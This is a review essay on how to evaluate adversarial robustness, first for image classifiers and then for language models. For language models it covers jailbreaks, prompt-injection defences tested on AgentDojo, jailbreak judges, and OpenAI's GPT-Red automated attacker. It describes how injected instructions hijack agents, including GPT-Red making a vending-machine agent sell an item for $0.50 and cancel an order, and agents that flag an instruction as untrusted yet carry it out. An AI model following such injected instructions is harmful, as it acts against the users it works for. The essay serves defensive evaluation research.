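In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asks whether the path of an attack can reveal how robust a model is. The study uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and one small network design. Durgule trained one network normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the brightness range, and recorded every step of PGD-20 on 3,000 images per model.

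| Network | Accuracy at budget 0.1 | Accuracy at budget 0.2 | Similarity of successive gradients at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with budget 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.758 |
| Trained with budget 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.198 |

The loss rose similarly on both networks, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap in accuracy at budget 0.2 and concludes that loss curves don't reliably show robustness. But the curves come from attacks at budget 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves.

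Low gradient similarity accompanied masking in the networks that Zou and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, but Durgule's network with the lower similarity had the higher accuracy at both budgets. Low similarity may therefore be harmless in some robust models, or this network's gradients may be partly masked and its measured accuracy of 68.24% too high. Durgule trained it on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images, which produced masking in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments. Durgule also did not run AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients.

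Durgule found that the step at which each image first fails separated the models most clearly. This is close to measuring robust accuracy after every step, so it has the same weakness as a step curve, which is that images will appear to survive to the end if the gradients are masked.

### What a failed check proves

The most useful checks produce an adversarial example. If Square, random sampling or FGSM breaks an image that PGD missed, the evaluator can lower the reported accuracy without knowing why PGD failed. An attack that fails with no budget limit, or on a planted example, has missed an adversarial example, but the evaluator must still check whether it also missed any in the original test. A high FOSC or a curve that is still falling is only a reason to try a longer or different search.

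These checks cannot prove robustness, even in combination, because each tries or measures only a few of the allowed changes. Passing a check rules out one way the attack could have failed. PNI's noise weakened the attacks in a way its designers' checks did not test, and nobody can list in advance every way a new defence might weaken an attack.

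## Does the same hold for language models?

Developers of language models also have too many candidates to run their strongest attacks on each one, but their attackers have different goals. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a harmful answer that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. The usual score for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, so lower is better for the defender.

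### What changes when the input is text

PGD changes each colour value by a small amount. Text doesn't allow this, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) with nothing halfway between them. An attacker can still compute a gradient, but it describes tiny changes that can't be made to real text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that this makes automatic searches over text very inefficient and close to random search.

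They also point out that researchers have no agreed perturbation budget for text. On CIFAR-10, the budget limits changes to an image so that a horse still looks like a horse and "deer" is clearly a wrong answer. A language model's instructions for a serious crime are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Two papers can therefore test very different attackers, and their scores may not be comparable.

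People can also find attacks that programs miss, which rarely happens with small changes to images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared an automatic search with the entrants in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the entrants succeeded every time. The comparison pooled the successes of more than 500 entrants, so it doesn't mean that one person would beat the search.

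### When another model keeps the score

A program can compare two labels to check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded. Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement, and people can't read millions of answers, so researchers usually leave the decision to another language model, called a judge.

Judges disagree widely about which answers are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that a classifier built to judge jailbreaks caught 97.4% of harmful answers, and that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65%. In a set with 100 harmful answers, the classifier would flag about 117 answers and the least sensitive language model about seven, so the choice of judge alone could change the measured attack success rate more than 15-fold.

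A judge's errors can distort the ranking of candidates if it makes more errors on some than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varies with the attack, the model and the type of request. Its human labellers read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated 5,205 of them harmless. Four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. These answers were unusually difficult, since the first judge had been wrong about most of them, so judges probably do much better on plain refusals. Even so, a developer could choose a model because its style of answering leads the judge to make errors.

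Judge errors also mean that adding attacks can inflate the measured success rate. With images, another attack can only tighten the bound on robust accuracy, because each adversarial example it finds is real. With a language model, suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An evaluator who makes 727 attempts at a request and counts any success would record a false success about 52% of the time, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

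### Ranking models with plain requests

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether a quick check ranks language models in the same order as a slow one. Their slow test pooled six published attack methods, which together made 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. A request counted as broken if two judges both flagged the answer to at least one attempt. Requiring both flags removes many false successes, but not those where both judges make the same mistake. The team tested 33 small open models (ones whose weights anyone can download), with more than seven million attempts in total.

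They compared the pooled result with three substitutes that take less computing time. Direct requests involve no attack, since the tester sends the harmful request unchanged and checks one answer. In prefilling, the tester supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Embedding-space attacks follow a gradient, as PGD does, but change the numbers that represent the text inside the model instead of the text itself. The times below are for one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

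| Test | Time per request | Time for 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | about 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Prefilling | about 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Embedding-space attack | about 5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Six pooled attacks | 1,731 seconds | 6 days |

At these speeds, the pooled attacks would take one processor about 200 days for all 33 models, while direct requests would take less than three hours.

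Of the three stand-ins, direct requests gave the ranking closest to that of the pooled attacks. Across six model families, their Spearman rank correlation with the pooled attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. Kendall's tau for direct requests was 0.83, so if there were no ties, about 92% of pairs of models came in the same order in both rankings.

The success rates themselves were very different. Direct requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the pooled attacks broke almost completely. Prefilling and embedding-space attacks had a closer linear relationship with the pooled result, so they predict the pooled success rate better. Among versions of one Llama 3 model, the linear correlation for direct requests was only 0.62, because several versions had a direct success rate close to zero.

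Those near-zero rates matter because a developer usually wants to choose between the most robust candidates, and direct requests are least informative about them. As with the catalogue of image architectures, very weak models can keep the correlation high even if the quick test often ranks the best few wrongly. Beyer and colleagues report correlations, not selection losses, so their result doesn't show how much robustness a developer would lose by choosing the model with the lowest success rate for direct requests.

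### Why the number of requests matters

With fewer than 50 requests, embedding-space attacks ranked the models better than direct requests did, but with 50 or more, direct requests did better. Beyer and colleagues explain that a small sample often contains no successful direct request, so it cannot distinguish between two robust models.

For example, if a model complies with 2% of direct requests, a test with 20 requests would record no successful attacks about 67% of the time. With 50 requests this would happen 36% of the time, and with 300 almost never. But even 300 requests may be too few to compare similar models. If a second model complies with 1% of requests, and the results are independent, the test would wrongly rank the first model as more robust about 12% of the time and show a tie another 8% of the time.

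Models that refuse more reliably need larger samples, so the minimum of 50 will probably rise as models improve. Larger samples are still practical for a developer, since 3,000 direct requests would take about 50 minutes at the measured speed.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Another experiment by Beyer and colleagues is closer to ordinary tuning. They applied circuit-breaker training, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, to a Llama 3 model and compared checkpoints from 1 to 300 training steps. For all three stand-ins, checkpoints with a lower attack success rate under the stand-in generally also had a lower one under the pooled attacks. The paper is inconsistent about which stand-in worked best. Its main text says that direct requests ranked the checkpoints significantly better than the other two, while a caption describes all three as similarly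 predictive.

The result supports using direct requests to follow a training run, but the test was fairly easy. If robustness increased steadily during training, counting the steps would rank the checkpoints just as well. The experiment doesn't show whether direct requests would reveal a sudden failure like catastrophic overfitting. A second experiment, with a form of adversarial training, compared only four checkpoints, which gives six pairs.

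### Static and adaptive attacks

Many developers test defences with a static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts. Such a set is quick to run and gives every defence the same test. An adaptive attacker instead revises the attack based on how the defended model responds.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared the two on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks such as banking and booking travel. They tested seven existing defences of four types. Prompting defences add markers or reminders around outside text. Filters are separate classifiers that look for injections. Hidden checks use a secret test or a second run of the agent to detect interference. The fourth type trains the model itself to ignore instructions in outside text.

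The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The static column averages five attack families, and the first adaptive column averages six attacks.

| Defence | Type | Static average | Adaptive average | Most successful adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
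| MELON | Hidden check | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 10.3% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching | Prompting | 17.1% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden check | 23.4% | 27.9% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 52.5% |

A developer who chose by the static average would pick PIGuard, which gave no measurable protection against the adaptive attacks. Choosing it over MetaSecAlign gives a selection loss of 21.3 points. Tau between the static and adaptive averages is 0.19 for all seven defences, but 0.67 without PIGuard. As with the margin-trained image classifiers, a few bad cases cause most of the disagreement.

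PIGuard's lead over MetaSecAlign under static attacks was only four successes in 2,100 attempts, so chance could easily have reversed it. But on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard again had the lowest static average, at 2.5%, and the highest adaptive average, at 18.8%. MetaSecAlign averaged 2.7% under static attacks and 5.0% under adaptive ones.

The size of the gap between static and adaptive results is uncertain because the two sets of tests used different cases. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence averaged 21.7% in the static tests and 41.8% in the adaptive ones. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that the team had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The most successful attack on the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so part of the increase probably doesn't come from attackers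 adapting to a defence. The different cases can't explain PIGuard's result as easily. On the same 40 cases, adaptive attacks succeeded 81 times in 240 attempts with PIGuard, 77 times with no defence and 30 times with MetaSecAlign.

Other defences have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

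### Why training on generated attacks left gaps

An obvious remedy is to have an adaptive attacker generate training examples, as adversarial training does for images. He and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B. They used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write injections, rewarding it when the agent both carried out the hidden instruction and finished the user's task. They then added its successful injections to the defender's training data.

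The defender improved on average but remained easy to attack. Across the five static attack families, the attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search succeeded in 16 of 40 cases, compared with 23 before training. The defender also became less useful, completing 49.5% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 61.9%.

The researchers attribute the brittleness to too little variety in the training attacks. Once the attacker found a wording that worked, it earned more reward for close variants of that wording than for new ideas. The defender then learned to recognise those variants. Most of the generated injections resembled two of the five test families, which may explain much of the average improvement. Single-step adversarial training of image classifiers fails in a similar way.

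They also blame what the defences look for. Most of the seven check whether outside text resembles an injection, and an attacker can reword the text while keeping the same goal. The attacker cannot change the user's original task, so RETA, the method they propose, trains the agent to reason about whether its next action follows from that task. It also gives the attacker an extra reward for strategies that its earlier successes don't cover.

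The table shows how different versions of the training performed on Qwen3-4B. The adaptive search is the one that was most successful against RETA.

| Training | Static average | Cases broken by adaptive search, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning against static attacks | 26.0% | 20 |
| Training against varied generated attacks | 4.2% | 7 |
| RETA, which adds reasoning about the user's task | 2.9% | 3 |

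Varied attacks seem to account for much of the improvement, although the versions differ in other ways. A separate test of the variety reward alone is less convincing. After five rounds of training, success under an unseen type of attack was 20% with the reward and 25% without it.

RETA completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the undefended model's 61.9%, so it didn't become robust merely by refusing to act. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrusted but carried it out anyway. Four of the six adaptive attacks had only 80 to 260 tries per case, so a more persistent attacker might find more failures.

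### How a good ranking can hide poor robustness

The high correlation in the study by Beyer and colleagues doesn't contradict these failures, because ranking models is a different task from measuring their robustness. The invented success rates below illustrate the difference.

| Model (invented) | Direct requests | Pooled standard attacks | Attack adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 30% | 95% |
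| B | 1% | 60% | 97% |
| C | 4% | 90% | 99% |

All three tests rank the models identically, so every rank correlation is 1. A developer who used direct requests to choose model A would have chosen correctly, but reporting either 0.3% or 30% as model A's attack success rate would be badly wrong.

The studies also used different final attacks. Several of the six methods in the pooled test search for prompts that work on the particular model, but Beyer and colleagues ran them with recommended settings and did not redesign them for each defence. Their correlation shows that direct requests can predict the results of standard attacks, but not that they can predict the results of an attack designed to defeat a particular safeguard.

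The type of defence probably matters too. The 33 models relied on what they had learned in training and had no separate filters. PIGuard is a filter trained on known kinds of injection, so a static set of similar injections mostly tests whether it recognises those kinds. Its score can improve a lot without the agent becoming better at resisting new wordings.

Direct requests could become misleading in a similar way if developers tuned against them. A model that learned to refuse only plainly worded requests would have a direct success rate of zero, but reworded requests might still succeed. The correlation of 0.94 comes mostly from existing models that nobody had selected for a low direct success rate. A developer who trains hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the fewest direct successes may find many more models that refuse only plain wording.

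### An attacker trained for development

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its own models. It learns through self-play, training as the attacker alongside several defenders (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting attacks and completing the user's task. GPT-Red can try an attack on a defender, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it, so it is adaptive even during training.

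Early runs with a single defender often produced an attacker that relied on a narrow class of attacks, much as in the prompt-injection study. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged more variety. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

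Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Developers can reuse this strong attacker to generate training examples and to test the trained models.

Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of a set of attacks succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each broad type of task and left agentic coding out of training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case.

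OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a much lower failure rate. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which appear in the conversation rather than in outside material, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures cover different kinds of injection, and some of the held-out attacks were included because they had been the most successful. Both can be correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.05% would think the model much more robust.

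### Comparing GPT-Red with people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers did in 13%. GPT-Red also succeeded against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the agent sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

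The competition result is strong evidence that automatic attackers have improved since the 2025 comparison, in which people beat the automatic search. But the two comparisons used different scenarios and defences, and the later one fixed the scenarios in advance. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try, and a test with fixed scenarios does not measure that ability.

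The tests of GPT-5.6 leave a related gap. When GPT-Red attacked it in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-Red was adaptive but not independent, because GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks, which is like tuning a model on its test data. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition. Those attacks were more independent but static, because people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red, who can supply attacks that are both new and adapted to the model.

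GPT-Red may also miss attacks that its training rarely or never covered. Its threat model for prompt injection usually lets it change one tool response, such as a web page or an email, or a limited set of files. A real attacker might plant material in several places and wait for an agent to combine it. Wallace and colleagues also say GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks. A low success rate for GPT-Red is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness to those attacks than to the text injections it was trained on most.

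## How should the tuning and final stages be divided?

Developers of image classifiers can keep their final test independent if they choose in advance which attack and which images to use for each decision, unlike OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, which was not independent. The table shows one way to do this for CIFAR-10, with 5,000 of the 50,000 training images set aside for validation.

| Stage | Images | Attack | Decision |
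|---|---|---|---|
| During each run | 1,000 validation images | PGD-40, with a loss not used in the training attack | Which checkpoint to keep |
| End of each run | 200 of the same images | Square, and AutoPGD aimed at chosen classes | Whether to reject the run as masked |
| After all runs | The same 1,000 images | AutoAttack, on about ten settings | How long the shortlist must be |
| Shortlist | The other 4,000 validation images | AutoAttack | Which model to choose |
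| Final test | 10,000 test images | AutoAttack and an adaptive attack | None |

### Before training starts

Developers have to choose the threat model before tuning, because the best settings for one attacker can be among the worst for another, as Zimmer and Karame found with their two black-box attacks. A developer who left the perturbation budget open could also look at the results and then pick the budget that made the defence look best.

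The threat model should state what the defender keeps secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. New random numbers drawn for each picture meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

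Choosing checkpoints on the first 1,000 validation images inflates the scores on those images, so the developer keeps the other 4,000 for a fresh and more precise comparison. If two models disagree on 10% of images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point on 1,000 images and 0.5 on 4,000. Holding out all 5,000 images removes a tenth of the training data, which may reduce robustness somewhat.

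### Which attack to tune with

The tuning attack should use a different loss from the training attack. When Gowal and colleagues used the margin loss for both, a model with masked gradients ranked first. Carlini and colleagues warn that the problem remains even if the training attack is the strongest known, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained on it.

A developer who trains with cross-entropy can tune with a margin loss aimed at one wrong class at a time. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, compared 20-step attacks on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 48.27% with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the ordinary margin loss and 51.36% when the attack tried each wrong class separately. Their faster version targets only the few highest-scoring wrong classes. It takes about 3% as long as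 AutoAttack and roughly twice as long as PGD-20, so a developer could run it after every pass through the training data.

### Checking every run for masking

Besides changing the loss, the developer needs an attack that doesn't use gradients, as the masked TRADES runs showed. The developer has to run this attack on every model, because masking can depend on the random seed.

Li and colleagues found masked gradients in seven of ten runs at one TRADES setting. Suppose a developer uses that setting and, like Gowal's group, keeps the better of two runs. The chance that neither run has masked gradients is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so 91% of pairs would include at least one masked run. Masked runs averaged 27.6% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 24.4% for unmasked runs, so the developer would nearly always keep a masked model.

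The Square attack would expose masking. In the masked run that Li and colleagues examined attack by attack, accuracy was 16.6 points lower under Square than under PGD-10, compared with less than 0.2 points in the regular run. A gap of 16.6 points is about 33 images out of 200, so a sample that small is enough to detect it.

A developer who rejects masked runs may have none left, because both runs are masked in 49% of pairs. The developer would need nine runs for a 95% chance of at least one regular run. Changing the setting, for example by using larger batches, would take less computation.

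Square can also miss a problem. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that had 56.64% accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy and 61.30% under Square. It looks normal for Square to be the weaker attack, but targeted AutoPGD, aimed at nine chosen classes, reduced accuracy to 35.93%. The procedure therefore runs both Square and targeted AutoPGD on the 200 images. If the defence makes random choices, both attacks must average over them.

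### How long should the shortlist be?

The developer should run AutoAttack on a sample to measure how much the overestimation gap varies between settings before dropping any. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes running AutoAttack on a sample of 1,024 validation images for each model.

The sample should include the highest-scoring settings and at least one setting for each training method and loss. Choosing at random is risky because, if six of 60 settings produced masked models, a random sample of ten would miss all six 32% of the time.

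If the gaps of all the settings lie within r points of one another, a setting more than r points behind the leader under the tuning attack can't be the most robust. The differences in gaps are too small to make up the deficit. For the six optimisers that Pang and colleagues compared, r was 1.37 points. A developer could safely have dropped Adam and AdamW, which were more than four points behind, and re-tested the four SGD variants. A sample of ten will probably miss the largest and smallest gaps, so the developer should allow a wider margin than the sample suggests.

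A simpler rule is to shortlist every setting within one point of the leader. The table applies this rule and two stricter ones to the six training losses that Gowal and colleagues compared under PGD-40, assuming that the developer then uses the final attacks to pick the best setting on the shortlist.

| Rule | Kept, CIFAR-10 only | Selection loss | Kept, with extra images | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
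| Top three | 3 of 6 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 1.04 |
| Within half a point | 2 of 6 | 1.48 | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| Within one point | 5 of 6 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 0 |

The most robust setting ranked third under PGD-40 without the extra images and fifth with them. The one-point rule kept it both times, but dropped only one of the six settings because the other five had such similar scores. Luck also played some part, because the gaps differed by about 4.5 points in each comparison, and a developer would have had to re-test all six settings to be certain of keeping the best.

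These scores come from 10,000 images. On 1,000 validation images, one percentage point is about one standard error, so the margin should be even wider.

### A budget for 60 settings

How much a shortlist saves depends on how much computation training takes. The example below counts everything in gradient steps, with two passes through the network equal to one step. It rests on these assumptions:

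- The developer trains each of the 60 settings twice, for 200 passes through 45,000 images. Each image takes ten attack steps and one weight update, which counts as another step.
- PGD-40 runs on 1,000 images after every pass.
- Square makes 5,000 tries per image, and AutoPGD takes 900 steps.
- AutoAttack takes the equivalent of 2,800 steps per image. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, counted 45.2 million forward and 11.2 million backward passes for AutoAttack on 10,000 images, using a network from Gowal's group with 57.20% robust accuracy.
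- The shortlist has ten settings, and the developer re-tests the better run of each.

| Stage | Millions of steps with a shortlist | Millions of steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| Training 120 models | 11,880 | 11,880 |
| PGD-40 after every pass | 960 | 960 |
| Square and AutoPGD on 200 images per run | 82 | 82 |
| AutoAttack on ten sampled settings | 28 | 0 |
| AutoAttack on 4,000 images per remaining setting | 112 | 672 |
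| AutoAttack on the test set | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 13,090 | 13,622 |

The shortlist saves only 4%. If it kept 50 settings, the same share as the one-point rule kept in Gowal's comparisons, it would save less than 1%. A developer who trains this way may as well run AutoAttack on the best checkpoint of every setting. The large saving comes from not running AutoAttack after every pass through the training data.

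A shortlist makes more sense when training is fast. With single-step training for 30 passes, the total would be about 1,250 million steps without a shortlist and 718 million with one, or 43% fewer. But Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven attack steps often masks gradients unless developers take special care, so the checks on each run matter more. Developers can also use fast training just to narrow the search, as Mendes and colleagues did, and then train the promising settings in full.

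### The final attack

AutoAttack is no longer an independent check by the last stage, because the developer has already used it to help choose the model. The adaptive attack is the independent part of the final test, and the developer designs it after fixing every detail of the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that broke 13 published defences. They read each paper and its code for reasons the defence might fail, then started with the simplest gradient attack on the whole defence and added complexity only when that did not work. In complicated defences, one or two components often provided most of the protection, so the researchers targeted those.

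They also checked that the loss was consistent, meaning that a higher loss always brings the attack closer to success. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if it maximises the loss. Many of the original designers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

The final score will often be a little lower than the validation score, and the developer should report it. If the score is far lower, the developer can report the failure or revise the defence. After a revision, Athalye and colleagues require an attack adapted to the new version. The attack that succeeded now belongs with the tuning attacks, because the developer used its result to revise the defence. Repeating only that attack would show whether the revision stopped it, but not whether a small change to the attack would make it work again.

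The test images have also influenced a decision. One revision probably reveals little about them, but many rounds could reveal much more. A developer who expects to revise can keep half of the test images for a second final test. For a score near 50%, this raises the standard error from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

### What to disclose

Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. ask for the first four items below. The other three let readers judge how much the selection may have inflated the result.

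- The threat model, and a claim precise enough for others to test, such as a stated accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker with full access.
- Accuracy on unaltered images, and the share of images that withstood every attack.
- Each attack's loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, and how the developer chose them.
- The code, and the weights of the exact model tested.
- The number of settings and seeds tried, and the number of runs rejected as masked.
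- The chosen model's score under the tuning attack next to its final score.
- The number of times the developer ran a final attack, and every change made between them.

Releasing the code saves other researchers a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that the team re-testing the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Only four of the nine papers had complete code available at the time.

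### Can a small group afford this?

AutoAttack is slow, which is a good reason not to run it after every pass but a weak one for leaving it out at the end. Gao and colleagues measured its running time at 65 to 100 times that of PGD-20, depending on the version, and call that infeasible for groups with limited computing power. But in the budget with a shortlist, all the tests other than PGD-40 add about 2% to the computation for training, so a group that can train 120 models can also run them.

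A group with one graphics card would train fewer models, but the proportions would be similar. Rice and colleagues trained their smaller networks on a single consumer card. At the speed Melis and colleagues measured, AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images would take one processor about seven hours.

A more efficient attack can also reduce the work. Liu and colleagues designed one that learns which starting directions work against a model and gradually drops the images that are hardest to break. On nearly 50 models, it always reached a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth as many forward passes. It was less than three times faster on several models whose original scores had been far too high. It also relies on gradients, so Square is still necessary.

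Averaging a network's weights during training can reduce the number of checks needed. Gowal and colleagues found that the averaged network stayed near its highest robustness for about 25 passes, so a check every five passes would probably be enough.

The need for expertise is harder to reduce, because Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated. But they say the technical tools already exist, so a small group mainly needs time to think about how its defence could fail. The search program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* can try many standard combinations first. If the group still can't build a convincing adaptive attack, it can report the AutoAttack score as an upper bound, state that nobody has yet tried an adaptive attack, and release the weights so that others can.
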